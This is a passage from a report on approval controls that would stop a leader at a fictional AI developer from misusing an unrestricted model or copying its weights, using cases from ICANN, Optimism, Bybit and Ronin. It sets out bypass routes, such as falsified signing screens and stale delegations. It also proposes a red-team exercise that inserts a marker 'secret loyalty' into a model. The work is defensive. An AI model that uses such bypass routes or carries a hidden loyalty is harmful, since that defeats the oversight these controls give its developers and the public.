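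Once staff held four sets of credentials, ICANN's leadership could activate the device without persuading any outsiders, when it would normally have had to persuade three. The audits and recordings were valuable because they could have exposed an abuse afterwards, but the people watching could not have prevented it. An AI developer should be more reluctant to accept later detection in place of prevention for model weights, because discovering that someone has copied them does not recover the copy.

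The plan also specified who could move from one option to the next. ICANN's president could choose option C, but only the board could choose option D. The head of the organisation could therefore proceed without the outsiders present, although only under a plan the board had approved. If an AI company writes a similar plan, someone outside the chief executive's reporting line should decide when it applies.

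ICANN also reduced the number of ceremonies it needed by signing nine months of material at a time instead of three. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) shows that the signatures covered the keys for three named quarters. A thief could not have used them to approve anything else, so the stockpile was much less dangerous than a copy of the root key. The next ceremony, in February 2021, again had seven local staff and produced nine months of signatures, according to *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan* (Pavez, 2020). Together, the two reduced ceremonies covered 18 months.

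### Keeping Optimism's council available

Optimism's security council has to be ready all year round. In *Security Council*, a discussion on Optimism's online forum about setting up the council, one participant warned that a high threshold could delay an urgent bug fix because people in different time zones might be asleep or busy. The participant thought a threshold of 6 of 8 would be easier to manage than 9 of 12.

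If each member is available with probability 70%, the smaller council gets enough signatures within the hour 55% of the time, compared with 49% for the larger one. At 80% there is almost no difference, and at 90% the larger council does slightly better, with 97% against 96%. A larger group evens out individual absences, but this helps only if each member's probability of being available exceeds the fraction of members who must sign. Making members easier to reach therefore helps more than making the council smaller.

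Optimism's *Security Council Charter v0.1* set a 75% threshold and, where practicable, put safety ahead of liveness, the ability to act when necessary. Members normally sign at scheduled times. They must also prove periodically that they can still use their keys, and anyone who fails loses their seat. If fewer than eight members remain, control of the council passes to the Optimism Foundation. L2BEAT describes a mechanism in which a fallback owner can challenge the members and take over if they do not respond.

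The charter's fallback protects the network if members lose their keys, but it also adds a bypass coalition. On a council of 13, the foundation would normally need ten signatures to change the software. Under the fallback, it could take control if six members failed the check before anyone replaced them, so it would have to persuade only those six, and only to stay silent. A designer should therefore add every fallback to the list of paths. At the fictional developer, a shortage of approvers should leave the model locked until the board committee appoints more.

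Constant availability also costs money. The Optimism Security Council asked for 5.04 million of Optimism's tokens for the year to June 2027, to pay 13 signers and a coordinator 30,000 tokens each a month. A supporter commenting on the council's earlier request, *Security Council Operating Budget Seasons 8 & 9*, argued that members have to keep their keys within reach at all hours, even when travelling. A commenter on the later request said Arbitrum's council members earn $5,000 a month. At that rate, nine approvers would cost $540,000 a year, which a frontier AI developer could easily afford.

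### The time that reviews take

The council's workload has grown quickly. The Optimism Foundation's *Security Council Season 7 Retroactive Funding Request* reports 19 signing ceremonies in six months of 2025, up from six in all of 2024. The council had also started signing for five more networks.

Signers reported that fully checking a transaction took several hours. If ten signers each spent three hours per ceremony, 19 ceremonies would take 570 hours of their time. maurelian, who works on safety at OP Labs, the company that develops Optimism's software, describes a transaction that upgraded just two networks and involved more than 40 changes to each. maurelian adds that people given too much to verify are more likely to miss the most important items.

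OP Labs solved this by putting the upgrade procedure into a program that specialists examine once, in advance. Signers then confirm that the transaction uses the approved program, instead of examining every change it makes. This saves a lot of time, but signers have to trust the people who examined the program. maurelian assumes that at least one of the developer and the security reviewer is honest. An AI company using this approach would have to make sure that the two did not report to the same executive.

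The fictional developer can estimate its review workload by multiplying daily requests by approvals per request and minutes per review. With 40 requests a day, three approvals each and 15 minutes per review, the total is 30 hours a day, or three hours and 20 minutes for each of the nine approvers. Raising the threshold to six approvals would double both figures.

If approvers can spare only an hour a day, they will have about four and a half minutes for each request. Managers would notice a backlog, but they may mistake hurried reviews for efficiency. Suppose haste raises each lawyer's probability of approving an improper request from 5% to 20%. Under the rule of one seat per team, the chief executive's chance of success then rises from 11% to 37%. A company that asks for approval too often can therefore lose most of the protection the approvals were meant to provide.

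### Evidence from software teams

DORA, a research programme at Google, has spent years surveying software teams about approvals. It measures performance by how often a team releases changes, how quickly each change reaches users, how often changes fail and how quickly the team recovers. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014) reports an early finding that approval by an external body, such as a change advisory board, slowed teams significantly compared with review by colleagues and barely improved stability.

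DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) reports that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if a senior manager or an external body had to approve significant changes. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval led to fewer failed changes. They found support for the possible explanation that slow approval makes teams save up changes and release them in large, riskier batches. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers. In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023), teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance.

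These findings come from surveys, so they cannot show what caused what. DORA questioned people at a single point in time and found them through mailing lists, social media and personal networks, so the sample probably leaned towards teams that already used the methods DORA recommends. Struggling teams may also have more approvals because they struggle, since DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals.

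The findings also have little bearing on abuse by a leader, because a failed change in these surveys is usually an accident. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists a manager as an example of an "external body", so a team whose own boss must approve every change would count as having external approval. That boss is close to the opposite of the independent approver needed to resist a chief executive.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that colleagues review changes. This satisfies the common legal requirement that someone other than the author approve each change, even if the author and the reviewer have the same manager.

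DORA's evidence is a reasonable guide to how approvals affect speed and availability, but not to how well they protect against insiders. It suggests that an AI company should leave the checking of ordinary code changes to colleagues and automated tests. DORA also lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then have too little time for the risky ones.

### A different rule for each kind of action

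In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. If only a few have to agree, they can impose decisions that harm everyone else. This harm falls as the required number rises, and disappears under unanimity, because everybody then has a veto. But reaching agreement takes more time and effort as the number rises, especially near unanimity, where each person can hold out for a better deal. The best rule minimizes the total of this harm and effort. In this theory, a simple majority has no special status, and decisions that could do serious harm should require more people to agree than routine ones.

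Loyal subordinates complicate the theory, because requiring another of their signatures can make approval slower without making abuse any less likely.

The same trade-off can be put in dollars. The expected cost of a request has three parts:

- the probability that the request is improper, times the chance that the rule lets it through, times the harm
- the chance that approval takes more than an hour, times the cost of the delay
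- the cost of the reviewers' time

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an improper one from the chief executive, and that three reviews cost $75. Misusing a routine session does $100,000 of harm, and delaying one costs $500. An improper copy of the weights does $1 billion of harm, and delaying a legitimate copy costs $50,000. All these inputs are invented, and the subordinates decide separately:

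| Rule applied to each request | Routine session | Copying the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | $100 | $1,000,000 |
| Any 3 of 9 | $146 | $690,000 |
| One from each team | $125 | $113,000 |
| One randomly named approver per team | $405 | $45,000 |

For a routine session, requiring no separate approval is cheapest, but this result is fragile. If misuse did $200,000 of harm, requiring one approver from each team would be cheapest. For the weights, the cheapest rule is random naming, which is the slowest in the table. It stays cheapest unless the harm falls below about $300 million.

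The company can therefore sort requests into tiers. Most sessions can run under a standing authorisation, which approvers grant once for a whole project. It lists the people, the tests, the computers they may use and the number of prompts they may send. The gate opens any session within those limits and blocks all others, so a standing authorisation, like ICANN's stockpile of signatures, permits only what its approvers specified in advance.

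At 40 requests a day, the fictional developer receives 800 in a month of 20 working days. A tiered scheme might divide them as follows, with the standing authorisations as extra work:

| Request | Number a month | Who approves | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session within a standing authorisation | 740 | Nobody | None |
| Standing authorisation for one project for a month | 10 | One from each team, an hour each | 30 hours |
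| Session outside any authorisation | 56 | One lawyer and one other approver, 15 minutes each | 28 hours |
| Copying the weights, appointing an approver or changing the rules | 4 | One randomly named approver per team, two hours each, followed by a seven-day wait | 24 hours |

The total is 82 hours a month, or about nine for each approver. Reviewing all 800 requests under the rule of one seat per team would take 600 hours, with 15 minutes for each decision about the weights. The tiers allow eight times as much review time for each of those decisions, with less than a seventh of the total work.

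Tiering weakens some protections. For sessions outside any authorisation, the chief executive still needs one lawyer to agree but no longer needs both research and security, so the chance of success rises from 11% to 14%. A standing authorisation is a bigger risk, because a leader who deceives one lawyer gets an average of 74 sessions instead of one. The limits on prompts and computers therefore have to be tight enough that the company could tolerate the misuse of a whole authorisation.

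A leader can also try to move a request into an easier tier. A subordinate might describe an unusual test as routine, or copy the weights in many small pieces that each look harmless. The gate should classify requests by what they technically do, such as how much data leaves the secure system in a month, not by how the requester describes them. Changing the definition of a tier should require the full rule, like any other change to the rules.

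### Whether a frontier developer can afford it

The usual objection is that delay helps rivals. A company that waits for signatures while its competitors do not may release its models later and lose customers. It may also lose influence over how the technology develops, which some developers consider important for safety. If only the most careful companies accept the delay, less careful ones could take the lead.

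Slow approval could also do harm during an emergency. At the fictional developer, a single approver can stop a session, but repairing a system may require new access. If each approver has a 10% chance of responding within an hour in the middle of the night, the rule requiring one approver from each team would be met in that hour only 2% of the time. The 3 of 9 rule would do little better, at 5%.

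Putting approvers on call is a fairly ordinary solution to the night-time problem. If each of the three teams has one person on call who answers 95% of the time, all three answer 86% of the time. With two people on call per team, at least one from each team answers 99% of the time. But in teams of three, everyone would then be on call two nights out of three, so the company would probably need more approvers or generous pay. DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough to use in emergencies, which would also remove the need for a separate emergency path that a leader could exploit.

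Very few actions need the full rule, which is the best reply to the argument about rivals. In the tiered scheme, it applies to four requests out of 800, and the company can plan most of those. For example, moving the weights to a new data centre takes long preparation, and a seven-day wait can run during that time. Approvers can book an appointment, as Optimism's signers do, so the 34% chance of finding three named people within an hour hardly matters. The other 796 requests would face little or no extra delay if the standing authorisations were well written.

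This reply is convincing for copying weights and changing approval rules, which should be rare at any developer. It is less convincing for training, because of the constant fine-tuning that Forethought's paper on coups describes. If every run that could produce an unrestricted model counts as a sensitive action, such actions happen every day, and applying the full rule to all of them would slow the company's main work.

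A compromise would be to let researchers fine-tune freely inside a closed research system, under standing authorisations that limit computing power and the number of users. The full rule would then apply when someone wanted to move the resulting model out of that system or give it to more people. This would require few full approvals, but a leader's subordinates could still create and use an unrestricted model inside the closed system. The company would have to estimate how much harm they could do there before anyone outside the leader's reporting line noticed.

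## Checking that the design still holds in use

The fictional developer's approval rule can stop working even if no one changes it. Approvers get used to saying yes, employees change jobs, and temporary permissions stay in place after they are no longer needed. The company therefore has to keep testing the rule, and the chief executive should not control the tests.

### Approvals without reading

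Police in the United States often need a judge's warrant before they search a home. The judge does not work for the police, so is independent in the way an outside approver is supposed to be. But independence does not guarantee careful reading. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 applications made over three years through Utah's electronic warrant system. Judges eventually approved 98%, and over 93% at the first attempt. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one warrant in ten within a minute of opening it. Taking length and complexity into account, the study suggests that judges did not read many of the approved warrants carefully or in full.

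KSL NewsRadio (2026) reports that members of Utah's judiciary dispute these conclusions. A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself because police may apply only when they have a strong case, but that is a less convincing explanation for one-minute approvals.

An AI company that tracked only its refusal rate would face the same ambiguity. Under the tiered scheme, the fictional developer's legal team reviews about 70 requests a month. If one request in 1,000 is improper, the team will see one about every 14 months. Until one arrives, lawyers who approve everything without reading it will have the same record as careful ones.

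The company can find out sooner by sending the improper test requests suggested earlier. Suppose each of the three lawyers receives one a month. If they approve half of these requests, there is an 88% chance that at least one lawyer will approve one in the first month. Confirming that they are careful takes much longer. The earlier calculations assumed that a lawyer colludes 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the lawyers approve test requests less often than that would take 59 refusals in a row, or about 20 months of tests.

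Review times are a useful second sign if the company compares them with the length of the request. The tiered scheme allows 15 minutes for an unusual session, so a median review time of three minutes for those sessions would be a warning. An approver can leave a request open while doing something else, so the company should also record whether they looked at the logs or asked a question.

Counting failures afterwards is a poor substitute for these checks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes. That is reassuring about accidents, but those figures would not include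 a deliberately hidden change that a reviewer missed, because nobody would know to reverse it.

Code that trains AI models also seems to be getting less human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines over time for every type of change. Among the accounts that submit the most changes, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

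Hospitals have a similar problem with medicines that two nurses must check. According to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, observers found that nurses carried out the second check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most of the rest, the second nurse had already seen or heard the first nurse's answer, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse explained that a dose that was right on Wednesday was still right today.

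The recommended fix is for the second nurse to work from the original order before seeing the first nurse's result. The fictional developer's gate should likewise hide other people's approvals from each approver until that approver has recorded a decision. Approvers could still discuss a suspicious request afterwards and change their minds.

### Three honest signers at Bybit

Careful people can still approve the wrong thing. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The transaction needed at least three signers, and the thieves got their approval without recruiting any of them.

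*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the thieves had tampered with the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The signers saw a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers did not check the full details on the separate hardware device that held their keys. But Rivas and colleagues show that such a device would probably have displayed code that few people could read. Bybit had also approved a legitimate transaction of the same technical type in January. Telling signers to be more careful would therefore have helped little. Bybit's automated system for spotting unusual withdrawals did not stop the theft either.

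When all the approvers rely on the same display, one falsified screen can mislead them all, which undermines the approval rule just as sharing a manager would.

Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that permits only the few actions Bybit needs and describes each in readable terms. They also suggest hardware that displays what it is signing, and a separate service that compares each transaction with a fixed policy. The fictional developer could adopt all three fairly easily because it has only a few request types. An approver's device should use the data it is about to sign to write its own description, such as "copy the weights to this data centre". The legal team's devices should run different display software from the other teams' devices, and the people who maintain that software should answer to the board committee.

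Approvers also need to understand what they are approving. OpenZeppelin recommends that candidates for Arbitrum's security council show, before they take their seats, that they can explain what a sample proposal would do. It prefers practical demonstrations to standard tests, partly because candidates can share the answers to a standard test. A lawyer who could not explain the sample proposal would need a technical adviser from outside the requesting team.

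Criminals can also force honest people to cooperate. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. The thieves held both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Background checks cannot prevent such coercion. The seven-day wait before anyone can copy the weights should help, because criminals would have to hold their hostages and keep the approvers silent for a week.

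### An old permission at Ronin

Withdrawals from Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity, needed approval from any five of nine computers called validators. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them, so it appeared to need one outsider to approve a withdrawal.

Ronin's *Back to Building* explains why its design did not hold in use. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic and asked for help from Axie DAO, which ran another validator. Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022, attackers deceived a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and found that they could obtain Axie DAO's signature as well as the company's own four. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

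Sky Mavis did not notice the theft for six days. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the company found out only when a user complained about being unable to make a withdrawal. The notice adds that Sky Mavis had originally chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind, so it had accepted weaker protection in exchange for availability.

Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight. Here is how many outsiders the company would need under each combination:

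| Threshold | Old permission still active | Old permission withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 of 9 | 3 | 4 |

The higher threshold added more protection than withdrawing the permission would have, but it also meant that any two absent validators could stop withdrawals.

The same thing could happen at the fictional developer if a lawyer went on leave and let someone in security approve requests for them. Until that permission ended, the chief executive could fill all three seats with subordinates. The gate should accept substitutes only from the approver's own team and end every delegation after 30 days unless the approver renews it. A 30-day limit would have ended Axie DAO's permission before the end of December 2021.

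A company can look for this problem by listing every delegated permission and asking its owner what the permission is for. If the owner has left or cannot say, the company should cancel the permission. The list should include permissions held by software, such as AI agents.

### A new organisation chart

Suppose the fictional developer simplifies its management by having the general counsel report to the chief executive instead of the board committee. In announcing the change, the developer mentions faster decisions and lower costs, but not the unrestricted model. Nobody edits the approval rule, which still requires one approver each from research, security, and legal and compliance.

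Before the change, the chief executive needed one lawyer from outside their reporting line to get an improper request approved. Now all nine approvers are subordinates, so the chief executive needs no outsiders. The chance that an improper request succeeds rises from 11% to 67%, the same as the earlier figure for a leader who has won over the general counsel. Requiring all nine signatures would still not require an outsider's approval. The nested rule, which also requires approval from an outside institute or two evaluators, would do better because the chief executive would still need one outsider, down from two.

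Much smaller changes can do the same damage:

| Change | Outsiders the chief executive needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer moves to the security team but keeps a legal approval key | 0 | The former lawyer can still fill the legal seat |
| The head of security becomes acting general counsel | 0 | The legal team now has a manager who answers to the chief executive |
| One lawyer leaves and nobody replaces them | 1 | Two independent lawyers remain, though the rule can now tolerate only one absence instead of two |

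The lawyer's move is particularly easy to overlook because it looks like an ordinary promotion. If each of the three lawyers has a 10% chance per year of making such a move and keeping the key, there is a 27% chance that at least one will do so within a year. An annual review could take months to catch it.

If the rule excluded lawyers who report to the chief executive, as suggested earlier, the reorganisation would lock the model. That would be inconvenient, but it would force the company to bring the problem to the board committee. A less disruptive approach is to send proposed personnel changes to the committee's technical staff, who can calculate the effect of each change before it happens. The staff would need personnel records that the chief executive cannot alter.

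### Whether extra checkers help

Adding another approver to fix a weakness may make a company's access controls less secure. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned of a similar problem with guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about the rush to hire more of them after the September 11 attacks. He gave three reasons why more guards might reduce security. One fault, such as a traitor among the guards, can defeat several layers at once. Each guard may relax because others are on duty, which is known as social shirking. An organisation that feels safer may also take more risks.

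In a reply, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much depends on the numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Bunn tries versions in which each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, the results are:

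| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each multiplied by 0.85 | Each multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The same arithmetic applies to approvers if a single refusal can stop a request. Requiring five approvals instead of two would make the company much worse at catching improper requests under Sagan's assumptions, but would help under the mildest version.

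Bunn finds the multiplied versions more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and presumably would not if six guards were useless. He also points out that a site needs enough staff to have a two-person rule. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. But a simulation depends on its assumptions, and Bunn notes that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are. He recommends measuring them in exercises designed by people outside the guard force. An AI company could use its test requests to check whether approvers make more mistakes when they believe more colleagues will review the same request.

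Ten years later, Bunn and Sagan collected cases in which people relied on someone else to act. Before an army psychiatrist killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, two offices of a counterterrorism task force knew he had been writing to a suspected terrorist. Each office thought the other was monitoring the messages, and neither was. At the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee in 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences to a building that held weapons-grade uranium. A new alarm system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. Guards inside heard the protesters hammering on the wall and assumed it was construction work.

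Giving each approver a distinct duty can make collusion harder and may also reduce shirking. If each approver checks a different part of the request, none can assume that a colleague has covered their part, and it is clear afterwards who missed a problem.

When each approver checks a different aspect of a request, nobody covers for a careless approver. Under Sagan's assumptions, three people who all check everything are each 45% effective and together catch 83% of improper requests. If each instead checks only one aspect, a request with a single flaw depends on one person, so distinct duties help with such requests only if sole responsibility makes that person more than 83% effective. A request with flaws in two aspects is easier to catch, since two approvers who are each 75% effective will stop it 94% of the time. A leader's cover story will often contain several false claims, so distinct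 duties are probably worth having, but the company should test this.

### A review routine

The fictional developer could use the following schedule, in which the committee's staff means technical staff hired by the board committee:

| When | Check | Who does it | What requires action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change in jobs, managers, software or the approval rule | Recalculate the bypass coalitions | The committee's staff | Any senior leader would need fewer outsiders than the board's minimum |
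| Every month | Send test requests and compare review times | The committee's staff | An approver accepts a test request or decides too quickly |
| Every three months | List all delegations and emergency permissions | The committee's staff | Nobody can explain why one exists |
| Twice a year | Send an improper request from a senior executive | An outside evaluator | Somebody complies, or nobody reports it |
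| Every year | Try to defeat the whole system | An outside team | The team succeeds |

The company should recalculate which coalitions could bypass the controls before it moves the approvers' keys to a new cloud account, since one such account was enough to defeat Multichain. It should do the same before changing who can edit the approval rule or its lists of members. If a change would reduce the number of outsiders a coalition needs below the board's minimum, the company should repair the rule before making the change.

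Someone could cheat on these tests. Bunn and Sagan report that, years before the protesters' break-in, the contractor guarding Y-12 told its guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards earned top ratings, and the contractor received $2.2 million in bonuses. The chief executive and the approvers' managers should therefore not know when tests will happen, and nobody's pay should rise with the results.

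They should not be able to search the records of reports and investigations either. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, looked up his own name in the bureau's database to see whether anyone suspected him.

### Drills with a request from the top

The chief executive's test requests, suggested earlier, can serve as drills. The chief executive or another senior executive would follow a script from the outside evaluator, personally asking for something improper and saying it was urgent. The evaluator would record who complied, who refused and who reported the request.

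Two drills a year with the six subordinates would produce only 12 answers a year. If half of them complied, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, and the range would be wider if the subordinates had talked to one another. That result would still be enough to reject the assumption that each of them colludes only 5% of the time.

A chief executive caught making an improper request could claim that it was a drill. To prevent this, the evaluator should register every drill with the board committee beforehand, and the company should treat any unregistered request as real. Approvers should have to report improper requests even if they suspect a drill, because otherwise they might refuse a real one without reporting it.

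An approver who fails a drill for the first time should get training, not punishment. Bunn and Sagan recommend rewarding employees who find weaknesses, because organisations tend to marginalise people who complain about security.

People who refuse need stronger protection. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation for whistleblowers at AI developers. The fictional developer could require the board committee's agreement before anyone dismisses, demotes or cuts the pay of an approver within two years of a refusal. The committee should also interview every approver who leaves, because with only nine approvers, a pattern of retaliation would take years to show up in statistics.

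### Reporting to the board and testing the whole system

After each recalculation, the board should receive the smallest bypass coalition for every senior leader, in words a director without technical training can understand. For example, the chief executive's entry might read "two subordinates and any one of three lawyers". The outside evaluator should receive the full list and the records behind it, so they can repeat the calculation.

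Such a list would help an attacker decide whom to approach. The company could reduce this risk by giving the board job titles instead of names and telling the public only how many outsiders each leader would need. Hiding the list from the chief executive would achieve little, because they already know who reports to whom.

The calculation covers only the paths somebody has thought of. Forethought therefore proposes a stress test of the whole system, in which a designated team tries to get access to an unrestricted model and insert a secret loyalty into a model under development. The team works under conditions as realistic as possible, so the exercise tests the model's refusals, the security measures and the checks for hidden objectives together.

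To test protection against a leader, the team would need some of a leader's powers, including the ability to give instructions to staff, ask for new credentials and propose a reorganisation. A team limited to an ordinary engineer's permissions would mostly measure how well the company resists a lone thief. The team's members should also be able to act as a group. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which nobody rated a conspiracy of several insiders as a highly credible threat, although conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database.

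A fully realistic test would be dangerous, because a team that succeeded would hold the model the company is trying to protect. The company can instead put a harmless substitute behind the same controls and have the team insert a harmless marker rather than a real secret loyalty. A member of the committee's staff should watch throughout and be able to stop the exercise.

If the team succeeds, the company should add the path the team used to the list, repair the control and repeat the test. A failed attempt is weaker evidence about the control, because the team may have lacked time or imagination. Bunn and Sagan quote a maxim from security testers at Argonne National Laboratory that an assessment which finds few or no vulnerabilities is "worthless and wrong". The board committee should therefore choose the team, change it from time to time, and receive its findings before the chief executive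 does.
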